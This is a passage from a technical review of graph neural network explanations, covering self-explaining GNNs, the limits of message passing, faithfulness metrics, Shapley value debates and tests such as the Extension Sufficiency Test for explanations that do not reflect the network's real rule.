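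Azzolin and colleagues also compared the faithfulness of each explanation with that of a randomly shuffled one. A ratio of 1 means the real explanation is no more faithful than the shuffled one, and lower is better. On TopoFeature, adding the counting channel improved SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04, probably because its subgraph then had to represent only the cycle and not the red nodes too. On GOODMotif, SMGNN's ratio was 1.00 with or without the counting channel, even though small subgraphs should do well on this motif task and SMGNN classified 93% of the graphs correctly. The theory describes the explanation that ideal training would produce, so it can't guarantee that an accurate network has a faithful one.

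On five real datasets, the dual-channel networks were about as accurate as the originals. They used the motif channel for MUTAG, but mostly the counting channel for AIDS, a set of compounds labelled by their activity against HIV. To find out what that channel counted, Azzolin and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature with the value 1, so that the channel could easily count atoms, and pushed both channels to be much simpler. The self-explaining GNNs alone then had F1 scores of 68% to 70%. The dual-channel versions used the counting channel in at least eight of ten runs and scored 99% in those runs, where they essentially assigned a molecule to one of the classes if it had no more than about 13 atoms.

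No fragment could have expressed this rule. Every part of a small molecule is also small, so a single atom would be a trivial explanation, as it is for a class that lacks a pattern. A fragment might still have high support in the class and look like a convincing chemical reason.

The counting channel is limited to weighted totals, so it can express "no nitrogen atoms" but not "no nitro group", because nitrogen and oxygen also occur in other arrangements. The combining network could learn to predict "harmless" when the motif channel finds nothing, but the subgraph it displays for such a molecule would still be arbitrary. In *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Ragno et al. instead build logic layers into the GNN, so that it learns rules during training. They report that it predicts about as well as other models.

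## When the model responds to something other than the pattern

People often explain a classifier with this inference:

```
The pattern separates the classes.
The model separates the classes.
So the model uses the pattern.
```

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose every active compound in a dataset contains both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen), and the inactive compounds contain neither. A model that checks only for fluorine will classify every compound correctly. The carbonyl group also separates the classes perfectly, so both premises are true, but the model doesn't use it.

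In a case like this, checking that the pattern also correlates with the model's predictions hardly helps, because an accurate model's predictions are nearly the same as the true labels.

### Patterns that a GNN can't detect

Sometimes we can prove that a model isn't using a pattern, because no model of its kind could. Take two graphs with six nodes each. One is a six-node ring, and the other consists of two separate triangles. All nodes start with the value 1, and each layer of a simple GNN replaces a node's value with the sum of its own value and its neighbours' values:

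| | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Every node at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Every node after one layer | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Every node after two layers | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Sum over all nodes | 54 | 54 |

The GNN gives both graphs the same output, although one has two triangles and the other has none. Every node has two neighbours, so all the node values would stay equal even with more layers or a more complicated formula.

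The same thing happens with real molecules. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈, and each atom in one has a counterpart in the other that receives the same messages. A GNN that starts from the types of atoms and bonds can't tell them apart, even though only decalin has fused rings.

Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that standard message-passing GNNs can't count any connected pattern of three or more nodes if the copies have to be induced subgraphs. A kind of network can count a pattern, by their definition, if for any two graphs with different numbers of copies, some network of that kind gives different outputs. If extra edges between the pattern's nodes are allowed, these GNNs can count stars, which consist of a central node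 and the nodes attached to it. A nitro group together with the carbon it is attached to is a star, with the nitrogen at its centre. So such a GNN can learn to count nitro groups, but it has no general way to count triangles or fused rings.

A standard GNN can't detect the house in BA-2Motif either. In a graph with two separate houses, one with nodes A to E and the other with nodes A′ to E′, replacing the roof edges A–E and A′–E′ with A–E′ and A′–E leaves every node with the same kinds of neighbours, so a standard GNN's output doesn't change. But both houses are gone, because neither roof is a triangle any more. A standard GNN that classifies BA-2Motif perfectly is therefore using some rule other than whether a graph contains a house, which gives the same answers on those graphs.

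This also shows that we can infer little about accuracy from the theorem. A GNN can do well on a dataset if something it can detect happens to differ between the classes. If nothing does, it fails, which may be why all seven GNNs in Kojima and Karasuyama's comparison performed close to chance at telling an eight-node cycle from a nine-node one.

Other designs avoid the limit but need more computation. *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes k-GNNs, which pass messages between groups of k nodes and can count patterns of up to k nodes even before the first message. Looking for a five-node house in a 25-node graph this way involves nearly ten million ordered groups. Chen and colleagues instead apply a more powerful model to the neighbourhood of each node and combine the results, which worked for counting patterns in random graphs. Ordinary message passing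 still has the limit, as *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, so it is worth checking what kind of GNN someone used before concluding that it recognises a ring.

### A looser rule than the motif

A GNN that can't detect a motif may respond to something close to it. *GNNInterpreter* gives an example with an artificial dataset whose graphs have coloured nodes. Four classes each have their own motif, and a fifth, Others, has none. One motif, House-X, is a house with both diagonals drawn in its square, and another, Complete-4, is four nodes all joined to each other. The GNN classified 99.64% of the test graphs correctly.

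The method generated a graph that the GNN assigned to House-X with a probability of 1, although it did not contain the motif. The generated graph and the true motif had something in common: nodes of a given colour had the right number of neighbours, in the right colours. The researchers guessed that this was the GNN's real rule. They drew eight wrong motifs that also satisfied it and attached each one, at the same node, to the same 5,000 base graphs. They then did the same for Complete-4 with seven wrong motifs:

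| Motif attached | Class tested | Graphs assigned to that class, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True House-X | House-X | 4,990 |
| Eight wrong motifs | House-X | 2,749 to 4,403 |
| True Complete-4 | Complete-4 | 5,000 |
| Six wrong motifs | Complete-4 | 2,969 to 3,033 |
| A seventh wrong motif | Complete-4 | 2 |

The GNN accepts many graphs without the motif. But the guess can't be the whole rule either, because the seventh motif satisfies it and the GNN almost always rejects graphs with that motif. The GNN accepts the other wrong motifs with some base graphs and rejects them with others, so its output must depend partly on the rest of the graph.

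The GNN's high accuracy concealed this, even though the dataset contained graphs that almost matched the pattern. The researchers made the graphs in the Others class by attaching a motif with one edge missing. Removing an edge changes how many neighbours two of the nodes have, which message passing can detect. The wrong motifs in the test gave each node the right neighbours, and the GNN had probably never been trained to reject a graph like that.

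*GNNInterpreter* also reports how several GNNs classified 1,000 random graphs each. On four datasets, most of the probability went to the negative class:

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Negative class | Its average probability on random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.7% | Non-mutagen | 0.93 |
| Cyclicity | 99.2% | Acyclic | 0.96 |
| Is_Acyclic | 100% | Acyclic | 0.86 |
| ColorConsistency | 99.6% | Inconsistent | 0.98 |

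Some of these answers are right. In ColorConsistency, a graph is consistent only if the colour of every edge matches the colours of its two nodes, which almost never happens with random colours. The Is_Acyclic result is more worrying because the GNN, which had perfect test accuracy at detecting cycles, was mostly wrong. The random graphs were Gabriel graphs, which join nearby points in a plane, and with 28 nodes they nearly always contain cycles.

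For MUTAG, the GNN's confidence in "mutagen" rises with the number of nitro groups. It classified only 35 of 1,000 artificial graphs as mutagens when they had one group, 242 when they had three, and 604 when they had four. But the molecules in MUTAG have about 18 atoms on average, and four nitro groups on a pair of fused rings would take 22. The GNN must therefore recognise most real mutagens partly by something other than nitro groups, such as their rings.

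### Fragments that go with the right answer

A model can also rely on a part that merely tends to accompany the pattern. Checking for this in chemistry requires knowing the correct rule. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues therefore made up 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein, such as one that required a fluoride and a carbonyl group. They labelled real molecules by these rules and trained two kinds of GNN on each set of labels.

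They also balanced the data so that every combination of a rule's fragments was equally common. This kept the GNNs from substituting one fragment in the rule for another, but other parts of the molecules could still correlate with the labels.

McCloskey and colleagues then used a method called integrated gradients to score each atom. The method starts from a blank input, moves gradually to the actual molecule, and adds up how much each atom's features change the prediction along the way. The attribution AUC measures how well these scores pick out the atoms that matter under the rule. It is 1 if all of those atoms score higher than the others, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The model AUC in the table measures in the same way how well the GNN ranks binders above non-binders:

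| Rule for binding | Model AUC, both GNNs | Attribution AUC, graph convolution | Attribution AUC, message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999–1.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.99–0.995 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A low attribution AUC could mean that the GNN uses the wrong atoms or that integrated gradients scores the atoms incorrectly. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules at the atoms that had unexpectedly high scores. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine, ether and phenyl", and the GNN gave it a 97% chance of binding. They changed some ring atoms and inserted a carbon next to the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted chance of binding fell to 20%. They found at least one such edit for every rule without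 a high attribution AUC.

These edits show that the GNNs had not learned the correct rules. They don't show how often this matters, because the researchers chose the molecules and edits by hand and needed only one success per rule.

A more realistic test used molecules from a drug-discovery dataset for ADRB2, a protein that responds to adrenaline. The rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged amine. The GNN's model AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was just 0.11, and only the charged amine consistently stood out. An edit that broke the rule lowered one molecule's score only from 0.999 to 0.995. The researchers hadn't balanced this dataset by fragment, so the charged amine alone was probably enough to identify nearly all the binders.

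Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found the same problem in simpler models that use a list of the fragments in each molecule. Adding inactive molecules that shared fragments with the active ones reduced the number of important fragments that the models missed. Most of the fragments that the models wrongly treated as important tend to occur alongside the right ones in molecules generally.

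Models that also receive the protein's structure can have a cruder version of the problem. According to *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, several studies found that such models separated binders from non-binders by features of the drug molecule alone.

Other results are more encouraging. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) found that the atoms its models relied on agreed with notes that experts had made before the modelling, across a wide range of proteins. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* found that the atoms with the highest scores tend to touch the protein. A model that had learned how binding works would be expected to highlight these atoms, but a model that had only memorised common fragments might do the same, because drugs for the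 same protein often share the part that touches it.

### Units that are active for one class

The inference is just as tempting inside a network. If a unit is active mainly for pictures of cats, it seems natural to conclude that the network uses it to recognise cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured how selective a unit is with this formula:

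```
selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)
```

Here m₁ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Selectivity is closely related to growth rate. If g is the ratio m₁ / m₂, the formula becomes (g − 1) / (g + 1), which rises with g, so selectivity has the same weakness as growth rate. A unit that is very slightly active for one class and inactive for all others gets the highest possible score, just as a jumping pattern does even if it occurs in only one molecule.

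To measure a unit's importance, Morcos and colleagues set its activity to zero and recorded how much worse the network performed. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance was just 0.095. In one that sorts small photos into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The formula's weakness can't fully explain this, because they got similar results when they measured selectivity by mutual information instead.

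Removing one unit may have little effect because other units carry the same information. Overall performance can also hide an effect on a single class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing selective units made the network worse at some classes but better at others. For an explanation of why a network predicts "cat", the relevant measure is how removing a unit affects performance on cats.

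Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks instead of removing units from existing ones. They added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Encouraging selectivity made all the networks worse. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, but it seemed to have fallen there too.

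This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need selective units to classify well, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because the penalty produces a different network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that selectivity in single units may be a misleading guide to how networks work, but later results show that this depends on where the units are in the network.

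In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger image classifier through training. Selectivity rose sharply at the start, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers throughout training, but more damage in the last group. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the network, while penalising it only after five rounds of training made little difference. Many selective units in a finished network may therefore be left over from an early stage when they were useful.

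Two studies also got different results from intervening on units that respond to a pattern in the input. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) finds 26 units in an audio model that respond specifically to classical music and jazz. Switching them off affected genre classification more than switching off random units did. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines a network that reconstructs images damaged by speckle, a grainy kind of interference. The activity of 36 units tracked the speckle closely, but restoring those units didn't improve the reconstruction.

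What activates a sparse autoencoder feature can also differ from what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a pattern in the input from features that influence which words the model produces next. A feature rarely does both, and the two kinds tend to appear in different layers. Amplifying a feature that only responded to input patterns hardly changed the text the model produced. *From Input to Output* (2026) also finds that in the middle layers, the texts that activate a feature don't reliably indicate its effect on the output.

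### The planted motif as an answer key

Many benchmarks score an explanation by how well it matches the motif that determines the true label. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that this is a poor answer key, because the GNN may not use the motif. There are four possible cases:

| | Explanation shows the motif | Explanation shows something else |
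|---|---|---|
| GNN uses the motif | Correct, high score | Incorrect, low score |
| GNN uses something else | Incorrect, high score | Correct, low score |

The score correctly rates the explanation only in the top row. A GNN may use something other than the motif because it is badly trained, or because it treats one class as the default and can predict that class without its motif. Even if the GNN does use the motif, part of it may be enough for the prediction. An explanation method can also score well without reflecting the GNN at all. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* gives the example of highlighting the nodes nearest to the one being classified, which scores well if the motif is among them.

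An artificial dataset called MixMotif seems to produce the bottom-left case. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces it to train GNNs on data where each motif tends to occur with a particular type of base graph, which a GNN can use as a shortcut. PGExplainer, the method that Luo and colleagues introduced along with BA-2Motif, still highlighted the motifs for a GNN trained on this data, much as it did for one trained without the shortcut. A benchmark would have given PGExplainer a high score, but we can't be sure how wrong its explanations were, because the biased GNN may have used the motif as well as the base graph.

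*BAGEL* (2022) raises the same objection to planted motifs. It instead adds misleading connections to the training data and checks that they change the model's decision before testing whether an explanation finds them.

Asking the model about a proposed pattern can expose some mistakes. Lv and Chen (2023), in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, compare three explanations for the class "mutagen" in MUTAG:

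| Fragment | Probability of "mutagen" for the fragment alone | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of six carbons | 0.0028 | Not reported |
| Carbon ring with NO₂ | 0.99998 | 91.2% of mutagens, 84.1% of non-mutagens |
| Two oxygens joined by a carbon | 1.0 | Mutagens only |

The SubgraphX method proposed the ring of six carbons, although the GNN classified that ring as harmless with near certainty. GNNExplainer proposed the ring with NO₂. The GNN strongly associates that fragment with mutagens, but its growth rate is only about 1.08. Lv and Chen prefer the third fragment because it does well on both growth rate and the GNN's association with mutagens.

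The score of 0.0028 shows that the ring alone isn't enough for the prediction, but the ring may still contribute to it. A high score for an isolated fragment is also limited evidence, because the GNN may process the fragment differently inside a molecule. The third fragment could also be rare, as many jumping patterns are.

Lv and Chen's own method picks a set of fragments by adding up several scores. Fragments score higher if the GNN assigns them to the class with high probability, and lower if they occur in other classes. Sets score higher if they cover many of the graphs and contain few fragments. Because the scores are added together with adjustable weights, a fragment that the GNN responds to less strongly can still be chosen if it is common, which may be a flaw, depending on what the explanation is for.

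### True to the model or true to the data

A chemist who wants to know what makes molecules mutagenic may not care which fragments a GNN uses. A pattern that separates mutagens from harmless molecules is useful to that chemist even if the GNN doesn't use it, and a faithful account of a GNN's shortcut would be a distraction.

Researchers have debated this choice mostly in connection with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gave the debate its name. Calculating a feature's credit requires deciding what the model would predict given only some of the features, and there are two common ways to do this.

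Take the model that checks only for fluorine, and suppose that half of the compounds are active. It outputs 1 for an active compound, and its average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide. The interventional approach fixes the known features and fills in the others at random from the whole dataset. The observational approach fills them in only from compounds that match the known features:

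| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has fluorine | 1 | 1 |
| Has a carbonyl group | 0.5 | 1 |
| Has both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for fluorine** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Credit for the carbonyl group** | 0 | 0.25 |

A feature's credit is the increase in output from adding it, averaged over adding it first and adding it second. The approaches differ because every compound with a carbonyl group in this dataset also has fluorine. The interventional approach gives the carbonyl group no credit because the model doesn't use it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this as staying true to the model. The observational approach, which is true to the data, gives the two features equal credit because they are equally informative about the class.

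Researchers disagree about which approach to use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional approach for nearly all purposes, because the observational one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional approach tests the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example above, these would include compounds with a carbonyl group but no fluorine, which don't occur in the dataset.

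*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that in one of the 2020 paper's cases, on gene expression in patients with a type of blood cancer, the observational approach found more of the genes that really mattered. A model may use only one of several related genes, and an explanation true to the model would then miss the others.

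This is a good defence of mining patterns to learn about a disease or a group of chemicals. It is less clear why such a pattern should count as an explanation of the model, since one could mine it from the true labels without training a model. A pattern can also be true to the data without being a cause. The observational approach divides the credit equally between fluorine and the carbonyl group even if only one of them makes the compounds active.

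The difference matters most when someone applies the model to new compounds. Suppose the carbonyl group is what makes a compound active, and a chemist designs a compound with a carbonyl group but no fluorine. The model will predict that it is inactive. An explanation true to the data would give the chemist no reason to doubt this, but one true to the model would show that the prediction depended only on the missing fluorine.

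## Testing a pattern by removing, adding or swapping it

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, one can change the pattern or its surroundings and run the model again. One has to run the model itself, not an imitation like GNNAnatomy's surrogate. One can delete the pattern, delete everything else, insert the pattern into an instance of the other class, or replace its surroundings with those of another instance.

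### Editing a molecule with a nitro group

Take a molecule with two fused carbon rings, a nitro group and a carboxyl group, which a GNN classifies as a mutagen. The scores below are invented:

| Input | Probability of "mutagen" |
|---|---|
| Original molecule | 0.95 |
| Nitro group replaced by hydrogen | 0.35 |
| Carboxyl group replaced by hydrogen (control) | 0.90 |
| Nitro group alone | 0.45 |
| A harmless molecule | 0.10 |
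| The harmless molecule with a nitro group added | 0.40 |
| Nitro group with the surroundings from another mutagen | 0.85 |

Deleting the nitro group lowers the prediction by 0.60, while deleting the carboxyl group barely changes it. Both groups have three non-hydrogen atoms, so the drop isn't just due to the molecule getting smaller. This is good evidence that the prediction for this molecule depends on the nitro group, but it doesn't show which feature of the group matters. The GNN might respond to any nitrogen atom in that position. Substituting a different group that contains nitrogen would test this.

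If deleting the nitro group had not changed the prediction, the GNN might still use nitro groups, because the fused rings could be enough for that prediction.

Adding a nitro group to the harmless molecule raises its score but doesn't change its label. Together with the deletion, this suggests that the GNN combines the nitro group with something else in the original molecule, perhaps the rings.

The swap proves little, because the new surroundings come from a mutagen and might have scored 0.85 without the nitro group. Using surroundings from a harmless molecule would be a harder test, but it would make the swap essentially the same as the insertion.

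The score for the nitro group alone is the hardest to interpret, because the GNN has never seen a molecule with three atoms.

All of this concerns one molecule. A claim about the whole class requires the same edits, including the control, on many molecules.

### Edited graphs unlike the training data

A GNN learns from whole molecules, so its training doesn't determine what it should output for a three-atom fragment or a molecule with a piece cut out. If the prediction changes after an edit, the reason may be that the pattern is gone or that the input is now unlike the training molecules.

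The strangeness can also bias predictions toward one class. For example, the GNN that *GNNInterpreter* tested on MUTAG strongly favoured "non-mutagen" for random graphs. With a GNN like this, almost any edit that makes a mutagen look odd could change the prediction to "non-mutagen". Deletion tests would then tend to succeed for mutagens and fail for non-mutagens, whichever part one deletes. A control edit of equal size helps to detect this, but only if it leaves the molecule looking equally odd.

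Even the meaning of "removing an edge" is unclear, a problem that *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) discusses for tests of this kind. Suppose a GNN averages the values of a node's two neighbours, 6 and 2, to get 4. Deleting the edge to the second neighbour raises the average to 6. Setting that neighbour's message to zero, but still counting it as a neighbour, lowers the average to (6 + 0) / 2 = 3.

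Replacing a group with hydrogen produces a real molecule, so it is better than leaving a gap. Other kinds of graph often have no such natural replacement.

### From edits to scores

Researchers have turned these edits into scores for comparing explanation methods:

| Edit | A good explanation should | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | Change the prediction | Fid+, PN |
| Delete some edges inside it | Change the prediction | RFid+, Nec |
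| Keep only the explanation | Preserve the prediction | Fid−, PS |
| Delete some edges outside it | Preserve the prediction | RFid−, some versions of Suf |
| Swap the rest for part of another graph | Preserve the prediction | Other versions of Suf |

Papers don't use these names consistently. Liu and colleagues use "Fidelity+" for the effect of removing the important part, as in the table, although they masked GraphOracle's similarities instead of editing molecules. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fid+ as a measure of how well the important part preserves the prediction on its own, so a value near zero is good, whereas it is bad under the usual definition.

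PS and PN come from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. PS, the factual score, is the share of graphs whose explanation gets the same label on its own. PN, the counterfactual score, is the share whose label changes when the explanation is removed. Tan and colleagues also built a method, CF², that searches for small explanations that do well on both. They compared it with three others on their reduced version of Mutagenicity:

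| Method | Edges in explanation | PS | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15 | 97% | 72% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.7 | 7% | 96% |
| Gem | 15 | 76% | 83% |
| CF² | 15 | 100% | 97% |

CF-GNNExplainer searches only for edges whose removal changes the prediction. Removing a few edges is enough to break up a nitro group on a benzene ring, but those edges rarely look like a mutagen by themselves. GNNExplainer selects edges to preserve the prediction, so it tends to include some that aren't necessary for it.

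CF² unsurprisingly wins, since it optimises nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. But only 65% of the edges it selected belonged to the benzene-nitro group. If the GNN relies on that group, about a third of each explanation is unnecessary, and neither score measures this.

### Scores that disagree

This blind spot is general. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that Fid+, PN and RFid+ don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. Suppose only one edge matters, and one explanation contains just that edge while another contains it and nine others. Removing either explanation removes the important edge. If the test instead deletes each edge with probability 0.3, the important edge disappears equally often in both cases.

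To solve this, they delete a fixed number of edges. If the test deletes one edge, it always removes the important edge from the short explanation but removes it from the long one only 10% of the time. They base this number on the average graph size in the dataset, because basing it on each graph's size would make the score depend on the rest of the graph. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% in an experiment with GSAT, RFid+ rose only from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

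Azzolin and colleagues also prove that faithfulness scores from tests that allow different edits aren't interchangeable. Depending on the model and the graph, changing the allowed edits can move an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other, so a score means little unless one knows which edits produced it. In practice the effect can be milder. They compared three networks on a dataset of motifs, first with a test that both swapped surroundings and deleted edges, then with one that only deleted edges. GSAT moved from second place to first on ordinary test graphs, but its scores (78, then 84) were close to those of the network it overtook (81, then 82). This change in ranking is weaker evidence than the proof.

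An explanation can also get a perfect score and be useless. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they never give two different neighbourhoods the same vector. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's classification is the whole graph, because every edge affects the probabilities at least slightly. The explanation would therefore be the same whatever the network had learned. This result concerns exact probabilities, so it doesn't rule out smaller explanations that preserve only the label.

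Self-explaining GNNs can avoid this result because their classifier is supposed to receive only the selected part, but information often leaks in from the rest of the graph. Many of these networks give unselected edges a low weight instead of zero, and the final pooling step may include every node. Restricting the pooling to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases where a small explanation made sense. Setting low weights to zero helped one network, RAGE, on all four datasets, but it cut GSAT's accuracy on one of them from 92% to 53%.

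Leaks can also reduce accuracy on new kinds of graph. A network that selects exactly the right motif may still fail when the surroundings change if its prediction depends on them. Across three networks and three datasets, accuracy differed less between familiar and unfamiliar graphs when explanations were more faithful and more consistent (a correlation of −0.83).

An explanation can do worse than a random control. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several self-explaining networks. According to Azzolin and colleagues' summary, the classifiers seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

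### A green node that signals the answer

In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which the selected part has nothing to do with the class. In their example dataset, RBGV, each graph has red and blue nodes and is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which are not connected to anything.

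A self-explaining GNN could solve this task as follows:

```
extractor:   select the green node    if red ≥ blue
             select the violet node   if blue > red
classifier:  green → negative
             violet → positive
```

This network is always right. Its explanation for a negative graph is the green node, although the network would never have learned the class from that node. The extractor does all the counting and passes the result to the classifier through its choice of node. Swapping green and violet in both halves of the network would give the same predictions with the opposite explanations.

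The green node has support 1 in both classes, so its growth rate is 1. But the network selects it in every negative graph and in no positive graph, so if someone mined the network's explanations for differences between the classes, the green node would look like a perfect jumping pattern. A pattern that appears in the explanations for only one class may therefore still occur in graphs of both classes. One can check for this by calculating the pattern's support in the whole graphs as well as in the explanations.

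Training doesn't rule out this solution, because it favours small explanations in GSAT, SMGNN and similar networks. A single node is the smallest explanation possible, and the error here is zero, so no other solution has a lower loss. Azzolin and colleagues show more generally that signalling with irrelevant subgraphs gives a loss no higher than showing the true motif, provided the subgraphs are no larger than the motif.

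### Why common tests miss it

Suppose a graph has six red nodes and three blue ones, so the network selects the green node. The usual edits all make this look like a good explanation:

- Removing the green node leaves the classifier undecided, so the node counts as necessary.
- Keeping only the green node leaves zero red and zero blue nodes. Red is still at least equal to blue, so the prediction stays the same.
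- Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes.
- Swapping in the surroundings from another negative graph gives another graph without a blue majority.

So the green node would do well on both of Tan and colleagues' scores. The removal test correctly shows that the classifier depends on the green node, but it doesn't show what the extractor's choice of node depends on. Swapping in surroundings from a positive graph would expose the problem, because the extractor would then select the violet node.

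Azzolin and colleagues propose a broader test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

1. Keep the whole explanation.
2. Delete each node outside it with probability 1/2.
3. Delete each remaining edge outside it with probability 1/2.
4. Run the whole network, including the extractor, on what is left.
5. Repeat this, 50 times in their experiments, and record the largest change in the prediction.

They reject an explanation if any of the 50 edits changes the label or makes the network very uncertain. Other scores usually average over edits, which can hide a rare edit that matters.

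With six red and three blue nodes, a random deletion leaves more blue than red about 9% of the time, so in 50 attempts EST would reject the green node with a probability of about 99%. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, 50 attempts would leave more blue than red even once less than 3% of the time. This probably explains why EST misses many false explanations on RBGV.

### False explanations without manipulation

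Azzolin and colleagues trained three self-explaining GNNs in the normal way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. One of them, DIR, always keeps a fixed share of the graph, and they set this share very low. The table shows what the networks typically highlighted in the runs they examined, and the average share of explanations that each test rejected:

| Network and data | Highlighted | Accuracy | Keep only | Delete edges outside | EST |
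|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, RBGV | Violet node, or one blue node | 98% | 28% | 30% | 70% |
| SMGNN, RBGV | Green and violet nodes, or nothing | 99% | 54% | 78% | 87% |
| GSAT, RBGV | One red or one blue node | 100% | 12% | 6% | 59% |
| SMGNN, digits | Background | 87% | 69% | 96% | over 99% |
| DIR, sentences | Punctuation and common words | 83% | 38% | 14% | 50% |
| GSAT, digits | The digit | 95% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
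| SMGNN, sentences | Emotional words | 83% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The digits are handwritten numerals converted to graphs, and the sentences have positive or negative sentiment labels. Every sentence contains one comma and one full stop, so these marks can't distinguish the classes.

The averages include some complete failures. In the runs examined on RBGV, the keep-only test rejected none of DIR's explanations, and none of SMGNN's for the negative class. GSAT's explanations are less absurd, since red and blue nodes do matter, but one red node doesn't show that the network compares two totals.

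The last two rows show that normal training can also produce sensible explanations. Nothing in the accuracy tells a user which kind they have.

Someone who controls the training can also plant false explanations deliberately. Azzolin and colleagues used planted ones as a benchmark, because a test should reject them. For comparison, they made networks whose explanations contained everything needed for the prediction, which a test should accept. The ranges cover three networks:

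| Test | False, RBGV | False, Mutagenicity | Sufficient, RBGV | Sufficient, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 4–5% | – | – |
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 21–70% | 1% | 1–22% |
| Delete edges outside it | 0–11% | 70–75% | 0–1% | 1–15% |
| Swap the surroundings | 0–3% | 99% | 76–93% | 35–86% |
| EST | 48–49% | 94–97% | 1% | 1–7% |

EST is the best test overall. With more than 50 edits, its rejection rate for GSAT on RBGV rose to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at around 17% or less.

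The swap test rejects nearly all the false explanations on Mutagenicity, but it also rejects most of the sufficient ones on RBGV. Azzolin and colleagues count this as a mistake, though it may partly reflect a stricter standard. For example, in a graph with two blue nodes, three red nodes guarantee a negative label if the test can only delete nodes, but not if it can replace their surroundings with those from a graph with 40 blue nodes.

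EST's random deletions can create very unusual graphs, so it may reject a good explanation. Azzolin and colleagues would rather it make that mistake than accept a misleading explanation. EST also can't detect superfluous parts of an explanation. On the sentence data, GSAT selected every word, and EST accepted all of these explanations. An EST that tried every possible deletion would accept prime implicants and anything larger that contains one. It would reject a trivial explanation that isn't also a prime implicant.

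If one already suspects a particular feature, swapping it can be more informative than deleting parts at random. Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corners of each digit image to match its class, and trained networks to highlight only the digit as their explanation. Accuracy was nearly 100%, but giving the corners another class's colours reduced it to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3% for GSAT, so both networks depended heavily on the colours. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, so they also needed the digit. Deleting random edges outside the explanation led to none of SMGNN's explanations being rejected, while EST rejected about half.

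### Explanations that change when repeated

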